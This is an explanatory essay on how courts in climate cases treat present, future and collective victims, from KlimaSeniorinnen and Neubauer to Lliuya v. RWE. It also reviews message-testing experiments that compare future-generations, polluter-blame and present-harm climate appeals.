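In 2016 more than 1,000 Swiss women of pensionable age, with support from Greenpeace, formed an association called KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland). *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) describes their case, which rested on heat that had killed unusual numbers of old people in Switzerland in the summers of 2003 and 2015. The association asked the government to cut emissions faster and, when it refused, went to court with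 four individual members as fellow claimants. Two Swiss courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the country's climate policy was adequate. They reasoned that warming did not affect the women intensely enough and that the suit was really an *actio popularis*, a claim brought on behalf of the public rather than by people individually affected.

The women then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council of Europe's 46 member states. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life, which the court had long applied to serious pollution. One of the four women died while the case was pending.

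In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights explained why its earlier pollution cases were little help. When a factory poisons its neighbours, a court can identify the factory, the neighbours and the filter that would have prevented the harm. Greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities, and carbon dioxide is not toxic at normal concentrations. It does harm indirectly, through warming that leads to extreme weather and disasters, and everyone is exposed to some degree.

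The court therefore had to decide how broadly to define victims. A broad definition would let almost anyone in Europe use the court to demand a new climate policy, but under a narrow one, a government could fail its people badly without anyone being able to complain. The judges added that those who would suffer most from warming were poorly represented in politics, which made a narrow definition harder to defend.

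### Four women who were not affected enough

For individuals, the court chose the narrow definition. A person who complains that a state has done too little about climate change must show two things:

- **High intensity of exposure.** The harm that the state's action or inaction causes her, or the risk of it, must be significant in level and severity.
- **A pressing need for individual protection.** Reasonable measures to reduce the harm must be absent or inadequate.

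The judges called the threshold "especially high". To apply it, they consider how likely and imminent the harm is, how long it will last, how it affects the applicant's health, and how vulnerable she is.

All four women's claims failed. The court accepted that heatwaves kill older women in particular, but held that belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. Three had submitted medical records and described their difficulties in hot weather. The judges agreed that heat had reduced their quality of life, but found that none had a critical condition she could not relieve with measures available in Switzerland or sensible precautions of her own. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

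Critics think the test is nearly impossible to pass. Kınık points out in *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* that an applicant from a vulnerable group has to prove that she is even more vulnerable than the rest of that group. But most of the science describes how heat affects populations. A study can establish that a hot week killed several hundred people over 75, but it can seldom establish that heat will kill a particular applicant.

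The judges applied the strict test to people who want the state to prevent harm through better general policies, but left open whether it also covers people who complain of a specific loss they have already suffered. A family whose home a flood has destroyed might therefore find it easier to establish victim status than a woman who fears next summer's heat. Under this distinction, the more a case is about prevention, the harder it is for an individual to bring.

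Mex Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis, is the best candidate to pass the strict test. He has a related condition that makes his nerves work less well as he gets warmer. According to Jezebel's *Can You Sue Your Nation for the Effects of Climate Change*, he cannot walk at 25°C and is nearly paralysed at about 29°C. He applied in 2021, and his case was still pending in July 2026. His exposure is hard to dispute, but Austria may argue that he doesn't need the court's protection, because he and his wife built a house designed to stay at 20°C all year and the Swiss ruling allows judges to consider what applicants can do for themselves.

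### An association with no named victim

The same court allowed the women's association to bring its case. To sue over climate change, an association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of its members would individually qualify as a victim.

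KlimaSeniorinnen met these conditions easily. By then it had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. The judges reasoned that climate cases are expensive and complicated, that one ruling affects many people, and that associations may be the only way for those with little political voice to be heard. They found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. The country had set no carbon budget or other overall limit on its emissions, and had missed its own target for 2020. The judges also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association.

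This was a large departure from earlier practice. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, compares the Swiss case with that of Valentin Câmpeanu, a severely ill Romanian with no relatives. The court let an association complain on his behalf after he died. Câmpeanu had undoubtedly been a victim who could not sue for himself, but the judges in the Swiss case identified no such person. Sefkow-Werner suggests that they may have created a kind of second-degree victim, someone whose rights are affected by warming but who can assert them only through an association.

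The lone dissenter, Tim Eicke, objected that the majority had let in the *actio popularis* it claimed to exclude. He also thought that letting associations sue made sense only if no individual could ever qualify, but the majority had insisted that some might. He called the combination "the worst of both worlds". The majority's position is logically awkward, since it rejected the claims of people who can suffer from heat and upheld the claim of an association, which can't. It is easier to understand as a way of managing a docket, because it gives judges one well-prepared case instead of thousands of separate ones and still lets somebody challenge a government that has no serious plan.

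Kaminski (2026), in *On the road with the KlimaSeniorinnen*, recalls huge celebration at the ruling. But in June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. Wewerinke-Singh describes both a contested government report on compliance and further scrutiny by the Committee of Ministers, the body of European governments that supervises the court's judgments.

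### What the judges said about people not yet born

The court said that a state's obligations under the Convention extend to "those individuals currently alive" within its jurisdiction, and it did not give rights to future generations. But the judges still considered future generations in three ways that helped the association.

The judges held that later generations will probably bear a growing burden from today's failures and cannot take part in today's decisions. Politicians may therefore sacrifice them to short-term interests, which strengthened the case for letting judges review climate policy. The judges also allowed associations to bring cases, partly because burdens need to be shared fairly between generations. They required states to act immediately and set interim targets, partly to avoid placing a disproportionate burden on future generations.

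So someone born in 2100 has no claim at the European Court of Human Rights, but the interests of future generations helped KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of pensioners, gain standing there. Its statutes commit it to acting for the general public and future generations as well as its members, and the judges noted this when they assessed its standing. The court did not have to settle philosophers' doubts about whether an unborn person can hold a right, because an existing organisation had the right to sue.

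### Young applicants from Portugal and Norway

On the same day as the Swiss ruling, the court rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other states in 2020, after deadly forest fires in their country. The judges held that people in Portugal are not within another state's jurisdiction merely because that state's emissions help to warm Portugal. They rejected the claim against Portugal itself because the six had not first tried the Portuguese courts.

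These grounds had nothing to do with age or with whether the harm lay in the future, although commentators sometimes contrast the successful grandmothers with the unsuccessful children. The ruling on jurisdiction matters more for climate justice, because it means that a person in the global South generally can't use this court against the European states that did most to cause her losses.

In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights gave young people a clearer answer in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Six people born in or after 1993, three of them Indigenous Sámi, had joined Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth in challenging ten oil and gas exploration licences in the Barents Sea. They argued that young people would live with warming the longest and that warming was already damaging reindeer herding and fishing.

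The judges applied the Swiss test and rejected all six applicants. They accepted that warming threatens the Sámi way of life, but did not find that the hardship to the three Sámi applicants was of "high intensity". Several applicants described climate anxiety or grief, but had no medical certificates. In the court's view, none had shown effects beyond what any young Norwegian who knew about climate change might experience.

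The judges found that both organisations had standing, although Greenpeace Nordic has supporters and donors but no members. They again noted that the applicants acted for the general public and for future generations. They also rejected Norway's argument that the danger was too hypothetical because the companies had since given up the licences. The right to have a state assess environmental risks is meant to prevent harm, so it applies even if the harm never occurs. An organisation could therefore bring a human rights case with almost no link to a present victim.

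They still lost. The court held that a state must estimate the emissions from burning oil, including exported oil, before allowing a company to extract it. But Norway could wait to do this until the later stage when it approves production.

Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, criticise the ruling for ignoring how unequally warming falls on Indigenous peoples and the young. This is a drawback of letting associations bring claims in place of individuals. A group that represents everybody has less reason to explain how melting snow affects one herder, and judges have less occasion to ask. Heri and Jamali also list other climate complaints that the court had turned away since the Swiss ruling, one against Germany and two against Italy. A complaint by the Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign appeared to be still pending.

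### Campania, where an address was enough

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, the same court was much more generous to individuals. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, in an area where about 2.9 million people live. The judges held that the state had violated the residents' right to life. As ClientEarth's *Victim or not* emphasises, they found an imminent risk to life here, whereas the Swiss women failed the test for individual applicants. Residents only had to show that they had lived in one of the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected, not that the waste had caused a particular illness.

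The outcomes were reversed for associations. The court had heard one in the Swiss case but refused to hear those that had joined the Italian case, because an organisation cannot itself suffer harm to its health. It described the Swiss ruling as an exception justified by the special nature of climate change. Wewerinke-Singh reports that critics find this inconsistent, since other pollution can also cross borders and outlast the people who caused it.

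The difference is defensible because a list of towns limited the group of possible victims in Campania, even if that group was very large, while a similar list for warming would include every town in Europe. Still, the comparison shows that the Swiss women did not fail because their injuries were especially uncertain. Many residents of Campania could prove less about their own health than the women could, but they had a legal advantage because the hazard they lived near harmed only some people.

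### A future burden as a present loss of freedom

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found another way to deal with future harm in *Neubauer v. Germany* (March 2021). The claimants included people from Bangladesh and Nepal as well as young Germans, among them Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German organiser of Fridays for Future. They challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 but left cuts after that largely undecided.

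The judges found no breach of the state's duty to protect the claimants from climate damage. They found a breach of the claimants' freedom, by the following reasoning:

1. The constitution obliges Germany to protect the climate, and so eventually to stop adding greenhouse gases to the air.
2. Germany can emit only a limited amount before then. The government's expert council had put the remaining budget at 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020.
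3. The law allowed so much by 2030 that less than one billion tonnes would remain, under a year and a half's emissions at the 2019 rate.
4. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so after 2030 the state might have to restrict ordinary life severely.
5. Emissions cannot be taken back. By permitting them now, the law was already fixing how severe those later restrictions would be.
6. The law therefore affected the claimants' freedom at once, and parliament had to plan the years after 2030 so as to spread the burden fairly.

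The harm in this argument is the rules a future German government would impose, so nobody had to trace a flood to a German power station. That avoids most of the causal problems that troubled the judges in Strasbourg. The argument also treats the obligation to cut emissions as a protection of freedom, although opponents of climate policy often present it as a threat to freedom.

The German judges held that a person can be individually affected even if many others are too, so it did not matter that millions of young people could have made the same complaint. They stressed that the claimants were asserting their own rights and not those of the unborn. The constitution obliges the state to consider future generations but gives them no rights that anyone could enforce on their behalf. The judges also turned away two environmental associations that had brought their own complaints, whereas Strasbourg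 later admitted an association and turned away young claimants.

Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the law, dropping binding yearly limits for each sector of the economy, and campaigners went back to the constitutional court.

Neubauer, who was born in 1996, could complain about burdens falling in the 2030s because she expected to be alive then. The same argument extends to anyone already born, but it works less well for burdens that fall after everyone now alive has died.

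### Juliana and Held

American courts also require an injury, but the plaintiff must also show that the defendant caused it and that a court order could help remedy it. In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in Oregon in 2015, 21 people aged 8 to 19 accused the federal government of violating their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. Hansen joined as guardian for future generations, and one of his granddaughters was among the 21.

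In January 2020 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one against the young plaintiffs, although the majority accepted that some of them had suffered concrete injuries. One had left her home on the Navajo reservation because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly fled floods on a barrier island in Florida. The majority also found enough evidence linking such injuries to government policy for a trial. But the plaintiffs wanted a national plan to phase out fossil fuels, and the majority thought that only Congress and the president could devise one. An appeals court ordered the case's final dismissal in 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to revive it in March 2025.

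*Held v. Montana* succeeded with similar plaintiffs and a smaller demand. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment and requires the state to maintain it "for present and future generations". Sixteen young residents challenged a law that forbade officials to consider greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as coal mines. At a trial in 2023, they described smoke that worsened their asthma, and drought and fire on a family ranch. The state argued that they lacked standing because everyone in Montana suffered in the same way. The state supreme court rejected this argument and upheld the ruling in their favor, six to one, in December 2024.

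The judges in *Held* only had to strike down a law, which courts do often. Present injuries helped both groups of young plaintiffs get their claims considered, but the *Juliana* plaintiffs lost because the remedy they sought was too large. The *Held* victory in Montana was also modest. In 2025 the state legislature rewrote the rules, narrowing what officials must consider and limiting how they can act on it.

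### A farmer, a power company and a dead woman

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, lives below a lake that melting glaciers have swollen. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company that has never operated in Peru. Using Heede's figures, he argued that RWE had caused 0.47% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions and should pay the same share of the cost of protecting the city, or about €17,000.

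He relied on an ordinary rule of German property law that lets owners sue someone who threatens their land, so he did not have to wait for the flood. In May 2025 the appeals court in Hamm agreed that large emitters could in principle be liable under this rule, even to a neighbour on another continent. It still dismissed the claim, because its experts had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1% and expected any such flood to be shallow there. The court allowed no further appeal.

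Lliuya was a named, living and sympathetic plaintiff, and he had found a defendant that a court could reach, but his injury was not probable enough. The ruling may help people who live in more exposed places, and the judges' willingness to divide responsibility by share of emissions answers part of the objection that no single company melted the glacier. The case also shows that a private-law court that considers only one man's house will count a small chance of catastrophe as a small harm, even if thousands of people live below the same lake.

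A suit filed in Washington State that same month involved a very definite injury, the death of one woman. Juliana Leon, 65, died of overheating in her car in Seattle on 28 June 2021, when the temperature reached 42°C. Her daughter Misti sued Exxon, Chevron, Shell, BP and other companies, saying that they had known what their products would do and failed to warn the public. It was the first wrongful-death claim against oil companies over a climate disaster.

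Scientists had concluded within days that heat like this would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming. Her daughter's lawyers must also connect the heat to these companies, and the companies' conduct to the mother's death. Like Boulder's lawyers, they may struggle to show what would have changed if the companies had been honest. Because the claims rest on state law, a Supreme Court ruling against Boulder could end them before they reach a jury. If the suit survives, it will be a much stronger test of the effect of one identifiable victim than any charity appeal.

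### Two advisory opinions

In 2025 two international courts issued advisory opinions answering governments' general questions about climate change. An advisory opinion does not decide a dispute, so the judges could discuss future people without first identifying a victim.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America, went further in an opinion published in July, which recognised a right to a healthy climate. The right collectively protects present and future generations and nature, and it also protects each person harmed by climate damage. The court encouraged states to allow collective and public-interest suits, including by people who live in other countries. The European Court of Human Rights has resisted public-interest suits and suits by people abroad.

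Later that month, the International Court of Justice was more cautious about future generations but firm about harm to existing states. It said that a state that fails to curb its emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act, and may owe compensation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Whether individuals, living or not yet born, can bring claims depends on which treaties protect them.

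Neither opinion binds a government as a judgment would, but courts have begun to use them. The European Court of Human Rights cited both in *Greenpeace Nordic* to support its rule that states must assess a project's emissions beforehand.

### Did the law push the movement towards present victims?

The law cannot have started the change in framing, because activists wrote the Bali principles in 2002 and marched for climate justice in Copenhagen in 2009, years before most of these suits. The few early cases with present victims gave activists little encouragement. The Inuit leaders' 2005 petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and the Alaskan village of Kivalina's 2008 suit against Exxon and other companies both failed.

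There is better evidence that the law influenced whom campaigners put forward in court. *Intersectional victims as agents of change in international human rights-based climate litigation* describes being "directly affected" as crucial to the Swiss women's claim. A campaign free to choose anyone might not have chosen women over 75 to represent the future, but lawyers who had to find people already being harmed by heat had good reason to choose them.

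The Dutch case *Urgenda* shows judges moving in the same direction. In 2015 a court in The Hague let the environmental foundation Urgenda sue the state partly on behalf of future generations. When the government appealed, the higher court said in 2018 that it did not need to decide whether this was allowed, because people already alive in the Netherlands would suffer from warming in their lifetimes. Urgenda won both times, but as the damage came closer, judges could reach the same result without settling the harder question of whether a foundation can sue for future generations.

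Under the Strasbourg rulings since 2024, though, an individual with a present injury will probably lose, while an association that also acts for future generations can be heard without naming a victim. If lawyers respond to incentives, they will bring more cases through organisations and spend less effort finding the perfect claimant. In suits for money, the pressure to find an identifiable victim such as Boulder or Juliana Leon remains strong, because a company pays damages to somebody in particular.

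In most of these cases, the most successful claimant was a living person or group complaining about a future they expected to see, rather than a purely present victim or an unborn one. Teenage strikers are therefore almost as useful to lawyers as to a protest movement, though at the European Court of Human Rights they would do better to join an association before bringing a claim.

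## Experiments comparing justice and future-generations messages

Campaigners seeking public support can choose their message more freely than lawyers, who need claimants a court will hear, and many campaigners now use message tests to choose. Most of these tests include a control group that reads nothing. A message's lift is the difference in support between the group that read it and the control group. If 50% of the control group supports a carbon tax and 58% of those who read about grandchildren do, the grandchildren message has a lift of 8 points.

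Because these experiments assign messages to readers at random, a large enough difference between the groups' responses has to come from the message. The experiments are therefore better evidence about wording than any comparison of the movement before and after Copenhagen, though they are much weaker evidence about who will join a movement than about wording.

### The 23-country test

The best-known comparison comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, a non-profit marketing firm that John Marshall started after a career in commercial branding. In 2023 the firm surveyed about 58,000 people in 23 countries with the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and other partners, according to Health Policy Watch's *Love for future generations motivates people to support climate action*. Hadwen (2023) notes in *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition* that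 the respondents belonged to an online panel and opted in between June and August.

Marshall described the three messages in an interview for Cleaning Up's *This Is A Narrative War* (2024). One was optimistic about progress, one was about making polluters pay, and one was about the urgent need to protect the planet for the next generation. The researchers then compared how many people in each group gave government climate action the strongest support, 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports average lifts of 11 points for the generational message, 7 for polluter accountability and 3 for progress. The generational message had the largest lift in every country. Its lift in Canada was 14 points, according to Hatch's *One meme to rule them all* (2024). Marshall and researchers at Yale later published a three-message, 23-country study in the journal Global Environmental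 Change, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *John F. Marshall*.

This is good evidence that the older appeal still worked when much of the movement turned to a different one. But it doesn't show that people care more about future victims than about present ones, because none of the three messages was mainly about people in poor countries who are already losing their homes. The test compared an appeal to love with a message that blamed polluters, which left out half of the climate justice frame.

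The winning message also combined the next generation with urgency, so the result doesn't show which of them raised support. And because the researchers counted only the strongest support, some of the increase may come from people who already agreed and now agreed more firmly. There were many such people, since 77% of respondents in the whole survey endorsed government doing "whatever it takes".

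Potential Energy's earlier tests reportedly ranked polluter accountability first. *Talk like a human* (2024), Potential Energy Coalition's own guide based on four years of testing, makes the more modest claim that accountability messages are "in the top 10%" of the hundreds tried. That is compatible with the 23-country result, since a message in the top 10% can still do worse than one about children.

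### Is a four-point gap real?

The generational message did better by 4 points. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how many people read each message, as a smaller British test shows.

For Akehurst and Murphy (2022), in *A rising tide*, the polling firm YouGov divided 3,388 voters into a control group and ten groups that each read a different argument of 150 to 200 words. In the control group, about 29% named climate and the environment among the three most important issues facing the country. "Future generations", which 298 people read, had a lift of 9 points on this question. "Make the polluters pay", which 318 read, had a lift of 5. The gap is again 4 points, and its sampling error works out as follows:

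1. The lifts put the two groups at about 38% and 34%.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 298 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 318), which is about 0.039, or 3.9 points.
3. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.6 points either way.
4. The true gap could therefore plausibly be anything from 11.6 points in favour of future generations to 3.6 points in favour of the polluters message.

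So we cannot tell from the British result which message was better. Each group would need about 1,100 people to bring the margin of error down to 4 points, and about 2,250 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points.

The 23-country test was large enough to rule out luck as the explanation for its ranking. If the researchers divided the 58,000 participants evenly into four groups, each had about 14,500 people and the margin of error was a little over 1 point. In a typical single country, each group would have had only about 630 people, with a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the ranking in any one country proves little. Yet the generational message did better in all 23. If the two messages were equally good, the chance of this result would be about one in eight million. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who join survey panels and people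 who don't.

The order of the messages changed with the question Akehurst and Murphy asked. "Make the polluters pay" raised agreement that the government should be doing more about climate change by 8 points, and "future generations" raised it by 5. No message significantly raised support for specific net zero policies or willingness to pay extra tax across the whole population.

They ranked the messages by giving one point for each lift of at least 6 percentage points, across eight outcomes and three groupings of voters. This gave the messages 240 chances to score in total. By the arithmetic above, a lift over their control group of 272 people needs to be nearly 8 percentage points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. When they raised the threshold to 7 percentage points, "future generations" scored 10 and "make the polluters pay" scored 5, though some of those points are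 probably noise.

### Six countries and eleven messages

The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) commissioned Potential Energy's most recent research, which included a trial in November and December 2025 with about 41,100 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Canada. Each participant read one of eleven messages or none.

Messages about consequences did best, and were about twice as effective as those about jobs and innovation. In the United States, the most effective message was "Impact of Overheating Planet", about physical effects on people's daily lives, with a lift of 9 points. In Germany, the same message had a lift of 11.4 points, and "Unfair Costs", about households paying for pollution and climate damage, had a lift of 10 points. In France, "Health Risks" had a lift of 15 points.

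The effect of the "Anti-Corporate Greed" message, about fossil-fuel companies profiting at the public's expense, varied by country. Italy was the only country where economic and anti-corporate messages outperformed those about health and the overheating planet. The "Anti-Corporate Greed" message raised support for cutting fossil-fuel pollution by 20 points among right-leaning Italians, the study's largest effect on right-leaning people.

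That figure is imprecise and may be too high. The study split about 6,500 Italians into twelve groups, so roughly 540 people read each message. If a third of them leaned right, the comparison is between two groups of about 180 people and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The figure is also the highest of 66 (eleven messages in six countries), and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The direction of the effect is still interesting, because campaigners often assume that attacks on companies appeal only to the left.

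The trial did not include a message specifically about future people. The closest was "Protecting Nature", about preserving the natural world for future generations, which tied for first place in Britain with a lift of 9 points. A separate exercise asked people to choose between a climate message and the strongest opposing message, about higher bills for families. In Canada, people chose "Protect What You Love for Future Generations" 62% of the time, the highest rate for any message in any country. Britain was the only country where a message about energy security did better. These percentages can't be ranked alongside the lifts, because people can choose the better of two arguments without changing their minds.

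The 2025 results don't fit either side of the argument over framing very well. The strongest messages were about harm happening now, as justice campaigners would hope, but the victims were the readers themselves. "Unfair Costs" has the structure of an injustice frame, with blameless households paying for somebody else's pollution, but a family in Düsseldorf can get angry about it on its own behalf without thinking about people in the Ganges delta.

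### Today, 2030 or 2050

Most of these messages differ in half a dozen ways at once. A conjoint experiment avoids this by varying each feature independently. Watts and colleagues ran one with 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. They randomly varied whether a message presented a threat or an opportunity, its subject (health, the environment, the economy or migration), its scale (individual, community, nation or world) and its time frame (now, 2030 or 2050).

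Immediate, positive and global frames raised support for climate policy, as did frames about health or the environment. This is the cleanest evidence here that bringing the harm forward in time helps, because everything else in the message varied at random. However, it concerns when the harm happens rather than who suffers it.

Potential Energy gives similar advice in its guide, under the heading "The future is easy to ignore." The model sentence there is a promise to end climate change "before it's too late for our kids". The firm evidently sees no conflict between talking about today and talking about children, and there may be none. However, Potential Energy reports that messages about local impacts nearly always beat messages about global ones, while Watts and colleagues found that global framing helped. This disagreement matters for climate justice because most frontline communities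 live far from the voters in these samples.

Describing climate change as a present crisis can backfire. Potential Energy found that the phrase "The crisis is here, act now" reduced support among American conservatives. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers told some of 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are warming the planet, and told others that scientists also agree this is a crisis. The basic message corrected many misperceptions and slightly strengthened belief in climate change, but it did not directly raise support for public action. Mentioning a crisis had no additional effect.

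### Letters to and from the future

In another group of experiments, participants imagine someone who will live with the consequences. The largest is a megastudy, a single experiment in which many research teams test competing ideas on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6% according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school.

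That is far smaller than Potential Energy's 11 points, but the two numbers measure different things. Vlasceanu and colleagues averaged people's ratings of several policies, while Potential Energy counted how many people moved into the top category of a single question. A small shift in the average can move many people into the top category. Effects also differed between countries. UVA Darden's *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action* describes an intervention that raised policy support by 5% in Nigeria and lowered it by 3% in Serbia and the United Arab Emirates.

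Smaller studies found that thinking about their own child affects people's behaviour as well as their opinions. In experiments by Syropoulos and colleagues (2023), people who wrote a letter to their future child gave more to environmental causes than people who received a general message. Fornwagner and Hauser (2022) found that parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child watched than when a stranger's child did.

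*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies and tests whether AI-written letters can produce the same effect cheaply. The researchers recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. Some parents gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and GPT-4 wrote them a letter as if from that child in 2050, describing life in one future where society had acted on climate change and another where it hadn't. Others read a similar letter from a stranger living in 2050, and a control group read a factual report on the same two futures. Everyone then rated a package of climate policies on a seven-point scale and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

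Neither letter had a detectable effect on either outcome. Compared with the factual report, the child's letter changed policy support by −0.05 points (95% interval −0.25 to 0.14) and donations by 4 percentage points (−2 to 10). The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Parents who read a letter felt more empathy for people living in 2050, by more than half a point, but they also thought the good future was less likely. That may have cancelled out any benefit from the added empathy, although the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

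The result is more convincing for policy support than for donations, where a rise of several points remains possible. As the researchers had specified beforehand, the analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios. Of these, 659 were in the control group but only 515 and 480 were in the two letter groups, so people may have dropped out for reasons related to what they were reading. If the more sympathetic parents stayed, the letters should have appeared more effective than they were, but they still showed no effect.

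All three groups read about 2050, however, so the experiment can't show whether the letter or the factual account would have done better or worse than a message about present harm. It does show that a machine-written letter adds little to a factual account of the future. The parents received a letter, while participants in the megastudy and in the work of Syropoulos and colleagues wrote one. Writing an explanation for a child may persuade people in a way that reading one does not.

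### Our children or everyone's descendants

In nearly all of these experiments, "future generations" means children whom the participant knows or might have. Participants in the megastudy wrote a letter to a child they knew, to be opened 25 years later (Pomona College Magazine, 2024). In Britain, Akehurst and Murphy's future-generations message focused on "our children's and grandchildren's lives". They also asked readers to think of an 18-year-old, who was born in about 2004 and can already vote, and the world that person would face at 40.

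Such messages test people's sense of duty to their own descendants, or at most to young people already alive. We learn very little from them about duty to the people of 2200, whom Buchanan suspected most people would weigh quite differently from a son or daughter. The comparison of the two letters from 2050 comes closest to testing kin against strangers, but even there the stranger was alive at the same time as the parent's own child. So the winning frame in the 23-country test is closer to Hansen's appeal to fellow parents than to the Brundtland commission's appeal to all who will come later. It also overlaps with what young strikers said about themselves.

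### Messages about unequal harm

Only one of the experiments described here includes a message that resembles the case frontline communities make. In that experiment, *Phasing Out of Fossil Fuels Messaging RCT* (2024), the American polling firm Lake Research Partners tested five messages for the campaign group End Climate Silence. All 3,001 respondents had qualified as "alarmed" or "concerned" about climate change, so they are more like the people a movement hopes to recruit than like the electorate.

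In the control group, 67% favoured phasing out American use of fossil fuels. A message about how rich people have shielded themselves "while people in poor countries have suffered the brunt of the damage" raised support by 10 percentage points, as did a message about saving money. A message about leaving future generations a habitable planet raised it by 9 points, and one about corporations that had lied for decades raised it by 8. The four messages were effectively level, because with about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two messages was more than 5 points.

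The full texts make the comparison even harder to interpret, because each message mixes frames. The message on unequal harm describes the damage in poor countries, then warns that soon "not even wealth will protect people", which shifts the appeal from justice to the reader's own safety. The message on corporate lies opens with making the world better for future generations, and the one about future generations ends with a call to take on the people expanding fossil fuels. Campaigners mix appeals because it sounds natural, but as a result nobody can attribute the lift to a single frame.

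The three tests that put more than one of these appeals to readers on a common outcome give the following lifts, in percentage points:

| Test | Outcome | Future generations | Culprit | Present harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akehurst and Murphy, Britain, 2022 | Climate among top three issues | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Climate Advocacy Lab, 23 countries, 2023 | Strongest support for government action | 11 | 7 | Not tested |
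| Lake Research Partners, United States, 2024 | Favour a fossil-fuel phase-out | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The present-harm message ranked first in both tests that included it, but neither lead was large enough to rule out chance. The British version mentioned floods in Asia and fires in Australia, but moved quickly to flooded homes and dirty air in Britain, and it blamed nobody. The table therefore offers some support for talking about the present, but almost none for the full climate justice frame, in which distant people have a claim on the reader's own country.

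It would not be hard to design an experiment that separates these things, using four messages of equal length and similar vividness: present victims with a culprit, present victims without one, future victims with a culprit, and future victims without one. Because each comparison would pool two groups, about 1,100 readers per message would be enough to detect a 4-point effect. Two more messages could move the present victims from the reader's own town to Bangladesh. Potential Energy has surveyed far more people in a single year than this experiment would need.

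Research on how Americans respond to arguments about race and class gives some idea of what such a test might find. In *Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support*, English and Kalla (2021) described several progressive policies, including the Green New Deal, in terms of racial equality, class, both, or neither. The class frame was generally the most successful across racial and political groups. The racial equality frame did not help, and they concluded that it tended to reduce support. Many American campaigners define frontline communities partly by race, so that wording might also reduce support, though the experiment mostly tested policies unrelated to climate.

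Once one party has adopted the name "Green New Deal", readers may respond to the party and ignore the plan's contents, so McConnell treats the label as a "partisan cue" in a British experiment. "Climate justice" could have the same problem. According to Climate Advocacy Lab, Potential Energy's 2026 guide recommends "fairness" instead of "equity" or "justice".

More people seem to agree with the ideas behind climate justice than know the term. Ogunbode and colleagues (2024), in *Climate justice beliefs related to climate action and policy support around the world*, surveyed 5,627 adults in 11 countries. About two-thirds had never heard of climate justice, yet many agreed with its claims, for example that warming hurts poor people most. Those who agreed were also more likely to support climate policy and to take action. Because this was a survey, not an experiment, it can't show that the beliefs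 produced the support. Caring about the climate may instead lead people to learn who suffers from warming. The survey does show that campaigners who talk about unequal harm are often telling people something they already believe, which Benford and Snow would count in the frame's favour.

### Agreement, persuasion and action

People's own accounts of what persuades them are unreliable. In Lake Research Partners' test, 93% agreed with the future-generations message and 78% with the one about saving money, yet the two raised support for a phase-out by almost the same amount. Akehurst and Murphy warn that respondents asked to pick the best message may pick the most familiar. The same problem applies to one of the most quoted figures from the 23-country survey, that people chose protecting the next generation as a reason for climate action 12 times as often as creating jobs. The 11-point lift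 is better evidence of persuasion, because the survey figure only measures which reason people endorse.

Some researchers doubt that wording matters much. Bernauer and McGrath concluded in 2016 that simple reframing was unlikely to boost public support for climate policy, after finding that arguments about economic or health benefits did not reliably beat the standard argument about climate risks. Their finding can be reconciled with Potential Energy's, because a message can do much better than no message without doing much better than another reasonable message. In Lake Research Partners' test, for example, four quite different messages beat no message by 8 to 10 points but differed from one another by no more than 2. When the control group reads nothing, the measured effect also includes any change in answers made to please the researcher.

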